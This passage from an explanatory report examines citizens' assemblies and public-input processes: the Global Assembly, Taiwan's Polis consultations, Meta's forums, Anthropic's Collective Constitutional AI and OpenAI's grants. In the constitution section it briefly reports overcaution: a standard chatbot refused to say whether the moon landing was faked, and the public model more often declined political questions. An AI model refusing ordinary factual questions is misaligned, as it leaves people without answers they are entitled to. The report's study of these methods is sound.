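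The interview sample is a bigger limitation. The team interviewed 13 members in depth, all from Asia, Africa or Latin America, and nine of them described their finances as difficult. It deliberately chose people in hard circumstances to learn what the organisers might have overlooked. The interviews are therefore good evidence that problems occurred, but not of how common they were. The findings about deliberation are firmer because they also draw on transcripts and observation of sessions. Any bias in the surveys would be in the other direction, towards favourable answers. In the last survey, 97% of respondents called the experience valuable, but 30% of members did not respond.

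### Expected and actual influence

At the start, about 70% of the members expected the assembly to make "a lot of" or "considerable" difference. After COP26, little more than half did. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) compares these expectations with what the assembly achieved. The organisers' summary gives a much higher figure of 94% at the close, but it also counts members who expected only "some" difference.

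Neither the climate conference nor any government formally endorsed the declaration's recommendations, and the negotiating states seldom mentioned the assembly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Nicola Sturgeon, then first minister of Scotland, did praise it. Guterres called it a practical way of accelerating action through "solidarity and people power". Their praise supported the idea of a global assembly but committed nobody to the declaration.

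Members also presented the declaration late, on the first day of the conference. One organiser told Conway-Lamb and colleagues that much of the negotiating was already over by then. The organisers' website had announced an assembly "to influence COP 26", but they later described 2021 as a year for testing a prototype. They acknowledged that they had given members too optimistic a picture.

The organisers chose not to seek a formal endorsement from the UN climate body because they feared that powerful institutions would take over the agenda. They also assumed that institutions would ignore the recommendations unless outsiders put pressure on them. While the members drafted the declaration, the team debated whether to steer them towards coal and other fossil fuels, which were likely to be prominent in Glasgow, and decided not to.

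The members kept their freedom, but the broad question led to broad recommendations that negotiators could easily ignore. In their declaration, the members asked governments to uphold the Paris Agreement on climate change, share responsibility fairly and add a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Unlike the French members, the Global Assembly's members had no mandate from anyone in power and no one they could hold to a promise.

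Conway-Lamb and colleagues call the relation between an assembly and the institutions around it "coupling". An institution can control an assembly that is coupled to it too tightly and ignore one that is not coupled to it at all. They place the Global Assembly close to the uncoupled case. They recommend loose links with several institutions, in which each side can influence the other. For example, assembly members might discuss an item on the negotiators' agenda before the negotiators decide on it, while remaining free to question how they framed it. *Where next for global climate deliberation* also argues for expanding and even institutionalising the role of citizen deliberation.

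The organisers had reason to fear that states, if they chose the question, could keep awkward subjects out of it. The assembly was independent of governments, but its members still did not fully control the agenda, because the organisers and their experts had already chosen the subject, the question and the five-year horizon. A future assembly could let its members choose among several questions that an institution has agreed to answer.

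### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

The second assembly had slightly more members and considerably less time.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 99 | 105 |
| Countries and territories | 49 | 60 |
| Dates | 7 October to 18 December | 17 January to 14 March |
| Sessions | 20 | 14 |
| Hours for each member | 68 | 42 |
| Hours for all members together | about 6,700 | about 4,400 |
| Result | People's Declaration | 22 calls to action |

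The members again met in groups arranged by time zone, supported by local partners. Their question, as given in Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, was what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. This was narrower than the 2021 question, and "if any" allowed members to answer that nothing needed to change.

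Rich Wilson, who helped organise both assemblies, reports in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) that every call passed with at least 85% support. The call on farm subsidies took the longest to agree. According to Wilson, most public subsidies reward the size of a farm's operation, and the members wanted at least three-quarters of the money to reward sustainable practice instead.

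The members also voted to protect forests and to phase down industrial animal farming, which takes up land that was once forest. Support for this position rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among people from livestock-farming communities. The members called for binding standards and penalties for companies and governments that profit from clearing forests, and rejected the idea that shoppers should solve the problem by buying different food.

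Wilson insists that nobody engineered the shift on animal farming. He may well be right, but the experience of 2021 suggests that the choice of witnesses and reading can steer a group unintentionally. The change of 29 points shows that members changed their minds, but not whether they were persuaded by each other, the experts or the selection of evidence. The high level of agreement is just as hard to interpret, because people may vote for a proposal out of conviction or politeness, or because it is vague. The call on subsidies is the most convincing example, because it contains a figure that members could dispute and apparently did.

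The second assembly also had the support of a government, which the first lacked. The coalition behind it includes the government of Brazil, which held the presidency of COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference, and the organisers aim to feed the assembly's calls into the UN climate process. Brazil cannot bind other states, however, and Wilson leaves it up to governments whether to listen. He writes that the fate of each proposal matters less to him than the proof that ordinary people can handle such questions. The proposals' fate may matter more to Ahmad Marzuki, a member who fishes off Semarang in Indonesia. He used to catch 20 to 25 kilos a day, and now he can struggle to catch four or five.

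## Taiwan's online consultations

The 2026 Global Assembly asked 105 people for 42 hours each. By contrast, in 2015 Taiwanese volunteers and officials asked a couple of thousand people to vote on short statements about Uber, the ride-hailing company, and used software to find where they agreed. In 2024, Taiwan's government instead brought together a random sample of people online for a single afternoon. New laws on related subjects followed both processes, but it is harder to establish how much the participants influenced them.

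### How Polis works

The volunteers used Polis (also written Pol.is), a platform where participants see each other's short statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply. The organiser supplies a question and a few opening statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that they left out reply threads so that individuals could not drag the conversation off topic. Audrey Tang, who helped run the Uber consultation and later became Taiwan's digital minister, argues in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* that people stop wasting time on divisive statements when there is no reply button. Anyone who wants the other side's votes has to write something the other side can accept.

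The software groups participants by their votes alone, without analysing what the statements mean. It works from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, in which 1 stands for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If someone has not seen a statement, the software fills in the average vote on it. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions in which the votes differ most and place everyone on a flat map, where people who vote alike are close together. Finally, it divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct.

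In later versions, participants are more likely to see statements that have won some support, that help place people on the map, or that are new. Other things being equal, a statement with no votes gets 81 times the weight of one with very many. Even so, people who come early and don't return never see the statements others add later.

### Counting agreement across groups

To find common ground, Polis scores each statement by how well it does in every group. For each group, it adds one to the number of agree votes and divides the result by the number of votes plus two. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

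score = (agree votes + 1)/(votes + 2) in group 1 × (agree votes + 1)/(votes + 2) in group 2 × …

Suppose there is one group of 900 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree, group of 900 | Agree, group of 100 | Total agree votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 855 (95%) | 10 (10%) | 865 | 856/902 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10 |
| Statement B | 675 (75%) | 75 (75%) | 750 | 676/902 × 76/102 ≈ 0.56 |

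Statement A would win an ordinary vote by 115 votes, but statement B scores more than five times as high. Adding one to the agree votes and two to the total matters only when few people have voted. A statement with no votes starts at a neutral one half in each group, and a single agree vote raises this to two thirds instead of 100%.

Multiplying the results gives the smaller group as much influence on the score as the larger one. This prevents a majority from outvoting a minority, but it also gives the minority something close to a veto. A hundred taxi owners defending a monopoly would have the same power as a hundred people defending a basic right. Scores are also hard to compare between conversations with different numbers of groups, because 75% support in every group gives 0.56 with two groups but only 0.24 with five.

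### The Uber consultation

Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a Taiwanese network of civic programmers, ran Polis as part of a larger process called vTaiwan. They had built vTaiwan at a minister's request after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which students occupied parliament to protest against a trade agreement with China. The online vote came first, followed by public meetings with officials, experts and the interested parties. The government promised to act on the points of agreement or explain, point by point, why it would not. This was similar to the Irish government's promise to respond to each of its assembly's recommendations, and more cautious than Macron's promise to the French convention.

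The consultation concerned UberX, a service in which private drivers carried paying passengers without a taxi licence. Rey's *UberX 自用車載客* reproduces the invitation, which told participants to begin each statement with "I feel" and not to ask questions. It gave the aim as finding views that people on different sides shared, rather than counting supporters. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers through their own networks and used Facebook advertisements to reach a wider public.

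Close to 2,000 people took part, according to Small and colleagues, although Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* puts the number at 3,000. Only about 100 wrote statements. Moderators removed roughly half of the nearly 200 statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After the software dropped people who cast too few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained.

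The participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber. Supporters praised the service and considered it sufficiently regulated, while opponents complained of unfair competition and risks to passengers. Both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance, and both thought the government should use Uber's arrival to improve the taxis. The statement about improving taxis won 95% support across the groups, according to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, an account reposted by nishio. The wording mattered, because opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi service could be better.

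The results show where people already agreed, or came to agree once someone found the right wording, but not how many changed their minds, because the organisers did not survey them before and after. Dividing participants into pro-Uber and anti-Uber groups is also a simplification. *Sorting a Public?*, an academic study of the same consultation, found more nuanced positions in the statements than this division captures. Small and colleagues' figures support this criticism, since the map's two axes captured only about 28% of the variation in the votes.

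On 27 August 2015, the organisers took the points of agreement to a live-streamed meeting with representatives of Uber, the ministries, Taipei's largest taxi company and a drivers' association. The parties could reply to one another, which they could not do on Polis. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and offered to extend its insurance to Taiwan if the service became legal. The taxi side was willing to offer rides through an app if the law let fares vary with demand.

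In 2016, the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that passengers could book by app, with more flexible fares and without the usual yellow paint. But the consultation had not settled whether Uber had to follow the rules for transport companies. *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay* (Toh, 2016) reports that Uber was publicly urging President Tsai Ing-wen to let the people decide more than a year after the meeting. Parliament raised the fines for unlicensed services, and Uber suspended its operations in February 2017. It returned two months later with cars from licensed rental companies. The participants had agreed on much of what a fair rule should contain, but the government still had to impose the rule on a company that disputed whether the rule applied to it.

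### The 2024 assembly on AI and false information

By 2024, fraudsters were advertising on social media with AI-made videos of well-known people. Fraud by telephone and internet accounted for 18% to 31% of new cases at district prosecutors' offices, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. Tang, then minister of digital affairs, has often presented the March 2024 citizens' assembly as the response to these advertisements. In Tang's account, Taiwan could not censor the advertisements from above because it values its internet freedom, so the government asked the public what to do.

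The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages from 111, a number reserved for the government, to 200,000 random mobile numbers, inviting people to a deliberative assembly on using AI to improve information integrity. Someone still sent the invitation to Cofacts, a fact-checking service, where a volunteer judged it very probably genuine. *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one for every hundred messages. The organisers chose participants by lottery, balanced by sex, age and region, and recruited some people in digital trades directly.

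On 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten. Software developed at Stanford University shared out speaking time and encouraged quiet members to speak. Participants watched two short videos, discussed the options in two sessions and put questions to eight experts. Tang says an idea had to convince the other nine people in a group before it could advance. The groups chose their questions for the experts together, but the assembly's main result was a deliberative poll, which 436 people completed before and after the discussion, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024).

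The sample resembled the wider population in sex, age and region, but not in education or work, so Tang's description of it as statistically the same as that population is only partly accurate. About 88% of participants had at least a college degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. People without those advantages may be more exposed to online fraud, and the survey weights did not correct for education.

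#### What the participants concluded

Participants became more cautious about most of the proposals after the discussion. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83% to 56%. Support for suspending AI systems that broke information standards fell from 90% to 84%, and support for heavy fines from 90% to 86%. Support for having platforms detect AI-made content rose slightly. The participants seem to have recognised objections they had not considered before, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the discussion, the videos or the experts changed their views.

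Participants in the poll could support competing policies. The first topic was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. Afterwards, 85% agreed that platforms should have primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86% agreed that the government should. A group that had to draft a law, as the French convention's members did, would have had to decide what would happen when platforms and the government disagreed.

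#### From the assembly to the law

Parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July 2024, according to Tseng and Yang's *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*. This was 111 days after the assembly, whereas France took about 14 months to get from its convention's final report to a law. Taiwan's law came into force on 31 July, and in September the ministry designated four foreign advertising platforms that had to comply, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. The law bans large platforms from carrying fraudulent advertisements and requires a clear notice when an advertisement uses an AI-made image of a person.

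The assembly probably deserves only some of the credit for this impressive speed. Its four topics concerned false information on large platforms in general, and none mentioned fraud or advertising. The ministry wrote that the results would "correspond to" a bill the cabinet had recently proposed, which is a weaker claim than saying that citizens wrote the bill. The cabinet's proposals, which Taipei Times (2024) described in May, already required foreign platforms to register, appoint a legal representative, name their advertisers and remove scams. Government and opposition members then worked together on the bill in committee, according to the National Immigration Agency.

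On 17 April, the ministry put the participants' concerns to large technology companies, which said they were willing to submit their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. The participants' broad support may also have made it easier for politicians to confront the platforms. But a government that already had a bill and enough votes could have moved almost as fast without an assembly, so these 16 weeks are a poor measure of how long it takes to turn citizens' own proposals into law.

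### Recursive Public and AI governance

Tang's ministry had consulted the Taiwanese public on AI. In 2023, vTaiwan's volunteers joined Chatham House, a British think tank, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research group, to try their methods across borders. OpenAI funded the project as one of ten experiments in public input. The organisers called it Recursive Public because they wanted each discussion to feed into the next, so that people could revisit a question as the technology changed.

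*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of participants. An international group considered what the priorities for governing AI should be. A group of young people from around the world and a group in Taiwan considered the narrower question of whether an AI system's answers on subjects such as women's rights should depend on local laws and culture.

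| Group | Participants | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, on priorities | 528 | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| International youth, on local values | 327 | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Taiwan, on local values | 212 | 75 | 43 | 2 |

The international group mostly agreed when questions were broad. For example, 83 people agreed and four disagreed that civil society, universities, industry and open-source programmers should all help to regulate AI. Participants rejected a world government or a single global agency for AI but supported a permanent international forum. These majorities reflect far fewer people than the total of 528 suggests, since only 87 took a side on who should regulate AI.

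Agreement almost disappeared among the young people. They voted 144 to 106 that AI systems should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries, but 207 to 55 against giving different answers on women's rights from country to country. A company would struggle to follow both instructions. The table may exaggerate the disagreement, because its count appears to leave out statements that a large majority rejected. Still, Devine and colleagues reasonably conclude that consensus on AI in general may not carry over to specific decisions.

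The Taiwanese participants agreed on more than half of their statements about the same question. They shared a country and a language, and about 40 of them also met in person. The two groups voted on different statements, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the suspicion that a method that finds agreement within one society will find less between societies.

The project's international group had members from 52 countries, but 52% of them lived in the United Kingdom, about 65% were men, and half worked in or around AI. Organisers recruited them through newsletters, social media and professional contacts, without spending any money. Devine and colleagues defend this mix with vTaiwan's principle of including the important voices, whether or not they match the population. The principle works better for a dispute over taxis, where the affected groups are easy to name,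 than for AI, which affects nearly everyone.

The team sent the results to OpenAI and published them, but nobody had to act on them. The team acknowledged that it lacked the firm link to decision-making that vTaiwan once had through Taiwan's parliament, and it recommended that future projects connect deliberation to specific decisions or laws.

### vTaiwan's decline

By then, vTaiwan itself had largely lost that link. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists many topics that the volunteers handled in 2016 and 2017, including online alcohol sales, drones and company law, but only one each for 2019, 2020 and 2023. vTaiwan has described its later work as an attempt to keep discussions going after the government withdrew. At a meeting in November 2024, its members discussed whether the central government should make this kind of online deliberation a regular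 part of policymaking.

The government continued online participation on its own platform, Join, for which it adopted Polis. Small and colleagues call Join vTaiwan's successor, and half of Taiwan's citizens had signed up for it. But vTaiwan had no legal right to be consulted, so officials could stop using it without giving a reason. It also had little money. In g0v's public chat archive (2024), a volunteer reported that about 640,000 New Taiwan dollars (roughly 20,000 US dollars) remained from the OpenAI project. This was the first money vTaiwan had ever had of its own, and its members had no procedure for spending it.

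Voluntary work made the consultations cheap for the government but dependent on people's spare time and officials' interest. The French convention was far more expensive, but its facilitators' pay was secure while it lasted.

### Beyond one country

Polis can in principle handle any number of languages, because it analyses votes rather than words, though somebody has to translate the statements. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because the scoring method protects a minority only if enough of its members take part to form a group. In a conversation published by SayIt, a public archive of transcripts, Tang acknowledged that vTaiwan had relied on self-selected participants, whereas the 2024 assembly sampled the population. In a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba asked Tang what a wider process would need. Tang recommended running three methods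 side by side and put randomly selected assemblies first.

Even if everyone voted, Polis could hide a small country's opposition in a worldwide consultation, because it sorts participants into at most five groups by voting pattern rather than by country. Suppose that 100 members of the group of 900 in the earlier example come from one small country, and all oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores about 0.88 and looks like a near-consensus on the list of agreed points. Organisers could also count votes by country, but they would then have to decide which countries, languages or religions should be counted separately.

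Taiwan also had advantages that the world lacks. The ministry could reach people from a telephone number they had reason to trust, and one parliament could turn the result into law. Foreign platforms had to accept that law to keep selling advertising in Taiwan. No international body has comparable powers over the companies that build frontier AI.

### Tang's views in 2026

Tang, now a digital ambassador for Taiwan, still advocates citizens' assemblies and has proposed, with the political theorist Hélène Landemore, a worldwide deliberation on AI. On a personal website, Tang argues that democracy cannot be delegated and that AI should have a place in human decisions, rather than humans having a place in AI's decisions. The 2024 assembly followed this principle, since the software organised the conversation and people made the judgements. In the introduction to *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*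 (2026), an interview with Tang, Frazier writes that polls can give only a broad idea of how the public would judge different proposals for regulating AI.

Tang has argued both for care and against slowing everything down. In SayIt's *2026-07-29 NHK Interview* (2026), Tang recalled that early internet engineers who spent months perfecting security often found that everyone had already adopted a worse design. The web so spread without protection for credit-card numbers, and adding it took years. This could support involving the public before a technology spreads, but it also shows why a developer who waits for the public may lose to one who doesn't.

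In September, Tang told a Japanese television programme that checks on AI must be open and their results verifiable, but that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records Tang comparing AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang thinks computing power that would go into systems even less understood than rockets should instead go to uses that people know to be safe. Only the most dangerous projects would then be delayed. But somebody must first decide which projects those are, and Taiwan's parliament, which could set rules for advertisements shown to its own citizens, has no such authority over a model that an American company is still training.

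## Public input run by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies can change how their models behave without waiting for a parliament to act. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all asked the public how AI systems should behave. Meta holds deliberative polls, Anthropic trained a test model on rules that Americans had voted for, and OpenAI paid outside teams to try out methods of gathering public input. Some of these exercises reached far more people than a citizens' assembly can, but the companies chose the questions and remained free to ignore the answers.

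### How a deliberative poll works

Meta calls its deliberative polls Community Forums and runs them with the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. Meta first picks a subject that matters to society, involves hard trade-offs and concerns a whole area of policy instead of a single product. The lab and polling firms then recruit a representative sample of the population in each participating country. People who need equipment, an internet connection or childcare get help.

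Participants fill in a survey and study briefing materials, which the lab and other outside experts help to write. They then meet online in groups of eight to ten. Software developed at Stanford moderates the groups and manages speaking turns, much as in Taiwan's 2024 assembly. Between group sessions, participants question a panel of experts, who explain disputed points, raise further trade-offs and correct false claims. At the end, participants fill in the survey again. Stanford publishes the results, and Meta also receives the main themes of the discussions.

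The difference between the two surveys shows how opinion changed but not why, since a scandal in the news that week could also have changed it. Careful organisers therefore survey a control group of similar people who answer both surveys but don't take part in the event. If support for a rule rose by 12 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group, the event would account for about 8 points. This comparison still wouldn't show how much of the change came from the briefing and how much from other participants. Meta's outline of the procedure does not mention a control group.

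Participants in a Meta forum answer the final survey individually, so they never have to agree, and they can listen to a good objection and then answer as before. The French convention, by contrast, had to adopt or reject a speed limit that 40% of its members opposed. Meta's method is therefore better at measuring informed opinion than at producing a compromise.

### What Meta asked and what it changed

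The largest forum was about bullying and harassment in the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part. In groups of ten, they would have needed about 630 human moderators without the software.

| Forum | People | Countries | Average per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | 257 | 5 | 51 |
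| Bullying in the metaverse, 2022 | over 6,300 | 32 | about 200 |
| AI chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 | 4 | 386 |
| AI agents, 2024 | 887 | 5 | 177 |
| AI agents, six companies, 2025 | 503 | 2 | 252 |

A random sample of 200 people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the metaverse forum could give a rough picture of opinion in each country, which the 2021 Global Assembly was too small to do. But none of the later forums was nearly as large as the metaverse forum, and the three on generative AI covered only nine countries in total.

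In Meta's 2023 Community Forum, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated on what principles should guide an AI chatbot's dealings with its users. Stanford surveyed them before and after, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Broxmeyer (2024) explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta wanted other companies, researchers and governments to benefit from the results too.

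Meta held its next forum in October 2024, after people had begun to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa considered how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

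Cohere, Oracle and PayPal then joined Meta, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, and DoorDash and Microsoft followed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not listed as participants. In November 2025, the six companies' forum brought together 503 people from India and the United States.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They were more willing to let an agent act alone if it protected their privacy and asked for final approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

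In both countries, participants preferred agents adapted to their culture, as long as users stated their own preferences and the agent did not guess them from location or language. The young people in the Recursive Public project had voted heavily against giving different answers on women's rights in different countries. These results are compatible, because a person can want an assistant to respect her own customs without wanting her government's customs imposed on her.

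Meta's summary gives no figures on how much these views changed during the forum, and such changes are the main reason to run a deliberative poll instead of an ordinary one. In Taiwan's 2024 poll, for example, support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell after deliberation, so the first survey alone would have overstated it.

Kris Rose of Meta told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to use such results but that "the commitment is very real". Meta's overview of the forums, updated in March 2026, names one resulting product change. It says the metaverse forum played "a direct role" in adding mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds, to Meta's tools for people who build worlds on its Horizon platform. This result is real and traceable but small for a deliberation among 6,300 people, and outsiders have only Meta's word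 that the forum contributed to it. Meta says results can take time to influence products because the forums often deal with long-term questions, and it promises to publish updates.

### From public votes to a trained model

In 2023, Anthropic tried a more direct approach with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on those rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

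It built on a training method called Constitutional AI. A developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and an AI system judges which of two possible responses to a prompt fits a principle better. The developer then uses these judgements to train the model to give more responses of the preferred kind. Anthropic had written the constitution for its Claude models itself, and its paper *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledges that this gave the developers an "outsized role" in choosing the models' values.

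#### Choosing the people and the statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and region, but couldn't balance the sample by race. The researchers also included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and written off-topic statements. This improved the answers but left out people who may encounter AI only when an employer or a government office uses it on them.

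Participants used Polis, the platform used in Taiwan's Uber consultation, to vote on short statements about how the AI should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles. To reduce repetition and nonsense, they required people to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275. Many of those removed were duplicates or made no sense. Others concerned things a constitution cannot change, such as whether people with a criminal record should have access to AI. The moderators followed criteria they had set beforehand, but Anthropic admits that some decisions were subjective.

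The 275 remaining statements would have received only about 139 votes each on average, even if every vote had been cast on one of them.

#### Turning statements into rules

Polis sorted the voters into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked the statements by Polis's measure of agreement across all groups. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they added statements in ranked order until the public constitution had 95 too. They kept the length similar because they did not know how a very different document would affect the training.

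The last statements they accepted scored 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each to reach this score, or 76% in the smaller group if 95% of the larger one agrees. A simple majority was far from enough, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

This high threshold excluded the statements on which people disagreed most. One rejected statement put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. A citizens' assembly might have looked for a position between them or recorded a minority opinion, as the French convention did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they also left the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles.

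The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". After merging, each idea counted once, however many people had proposed it, whereas Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic was not sure it had struck the right balance between representing opinion faithfully and making the training work.

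About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and access for disabled people. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often listed behaviour to avoid.

#### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. For harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess, which means it would win about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness gap only just significant, although Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

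The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, race and disability. The test contains questions that a model may answer by relying on stereotypes.

The reduction in bias was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

The researchers also compared the models' answers with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The public model resembled every political group two or three percentage points less than the standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined political questions more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may prefer an assistant that stays out of politics to one that shares their opinions.

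The public model was more forthcoming about facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider it real, while the standard model refused to answer. These examples suggest that the constitution influenced the model, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how well it followed each principle, a question about constitutional training that *C3AI* (2025) notes was still open.

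The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and Anthropic did use the volunteers' rules to train one, but it was a small research model. Anthropic's account of the experiment contains no promise to adopt the public constitution for Claude. The participants did not discuss the rules with one another, and Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation might have produced more considered ones.

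### Interviews with 81,000 users

Anthropic's next large exercise reached about 80 times as many people. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how, during one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. Claude interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries in 70 languages. Saffron Huang, who had helped lead the constitution experiment while at the Collective Intelligence Project, led the study.

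The AI interviewer asked everyone the same main questions about their hopes and fears, then adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. For example, some people first said they wanted to automate their emails, then explained when asked that they really wanted more time with their families. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and Anthropic's researchers analysed them.

The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted AI to take over routine work so that they could do more valuable work. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human control over decisions (22%). Overall, 67% of those interviewed felt positive about AI.

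These percentages describe Claude users who agreed to an interview, so they are weak evidence about people who avoid AI or cannot afford it. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which Anthropic acknowledges may have made the answers more positive. About 23,000 participants lived in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times North America's population. An invitation open to 159 countries thus produced a less balanced group than the 2021 Global Assembly's lottery did.

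Anthropic collected 80,508 separate conversations, and no participant heard another's reasons. A translator who feared for her job and a shopkeeper whose business depended on cheap translation, for example, never had to answer each other. This makes the study a consultation rather than a deliberation, however thoughtful the answers were.

Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. The follow-up it describes is mostly further research, including a study of whether Claude improves users' wellbeing over time. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) quotes several of the people interviewed, including a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother because AI had finished some tasks. Such stories are worth hearing, but Anthropic cannot tell from them which rule to change.

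### Claude's constitution of 2026

A month after the interviews, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists company staff, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as its authors, and thanks outside reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen named reviewers, two of them Catholic clergymen. Anthropic thus took advice from people it had selected, without a lottery or a public vote.

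The public constitution of 2023 was a list of short instructions that people could accept or reject one at a time. In the 2026 document, Anthropic instead explains its reasons at length, because it believes that explanations are more likely to give a model good values. Voting on separate statements is a poor way to write such a text, because the most popular statements may not form a coherent argument. But when a company publishes its reasons, a citizens' assembly can question them.

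The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic does not say who must approve changes to the constitution. He thinks it is too early to make the text hard to amend, but he wants Anthropic to promise that it will always consult at least Amanda Askell, the constitution's lead author, and the latest Claude model, and announce when it overrules either of them. Under this modest safeguard, the public would learn when that happened but would still have no say in the changes.

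### OpenAI's ten experiments

In May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit parent announced ten grants of $100,000 for outside teams to experiment with democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The grants totalled $1 million, slightly more than the 2021 Global Assembly raised for a single process.

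Recursive Public, which vTaiwan's volunteers helped run, was one of the ten teams. Another, Collective Dialogues, found that people trusted a process more when it combined AI with non-AI steps, such as expert editing or a final vote. Rappler reports that 85% of this team's participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to a policy as new issues arose and AI changed. Taking part also made people more likely to believe that the public could help guide AI. This is encouraging, though participants may think well of the exercise partly because they have just given their time to it.

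The teams struggled to recruit people with poor internet access, to turn conflicting opinions into a coherent text and to make their methods open enough for the public to trust. Small, separate grants were a good way to search for methods, because one team could fail without spoiling the others' work. But the teams had no authority over any model and could only give their findings to OpenAI.

OpenAI planned to close this gap. In an event summary, it said it was designing a complete process for collecting outsiders' views and using them to train its models. This was more ambitious than funding experiments because it would have connected public input to the company's main product. The statement did not commit OpenAI to consulting a particular public, using a particular voting rule or meeting a deadline.

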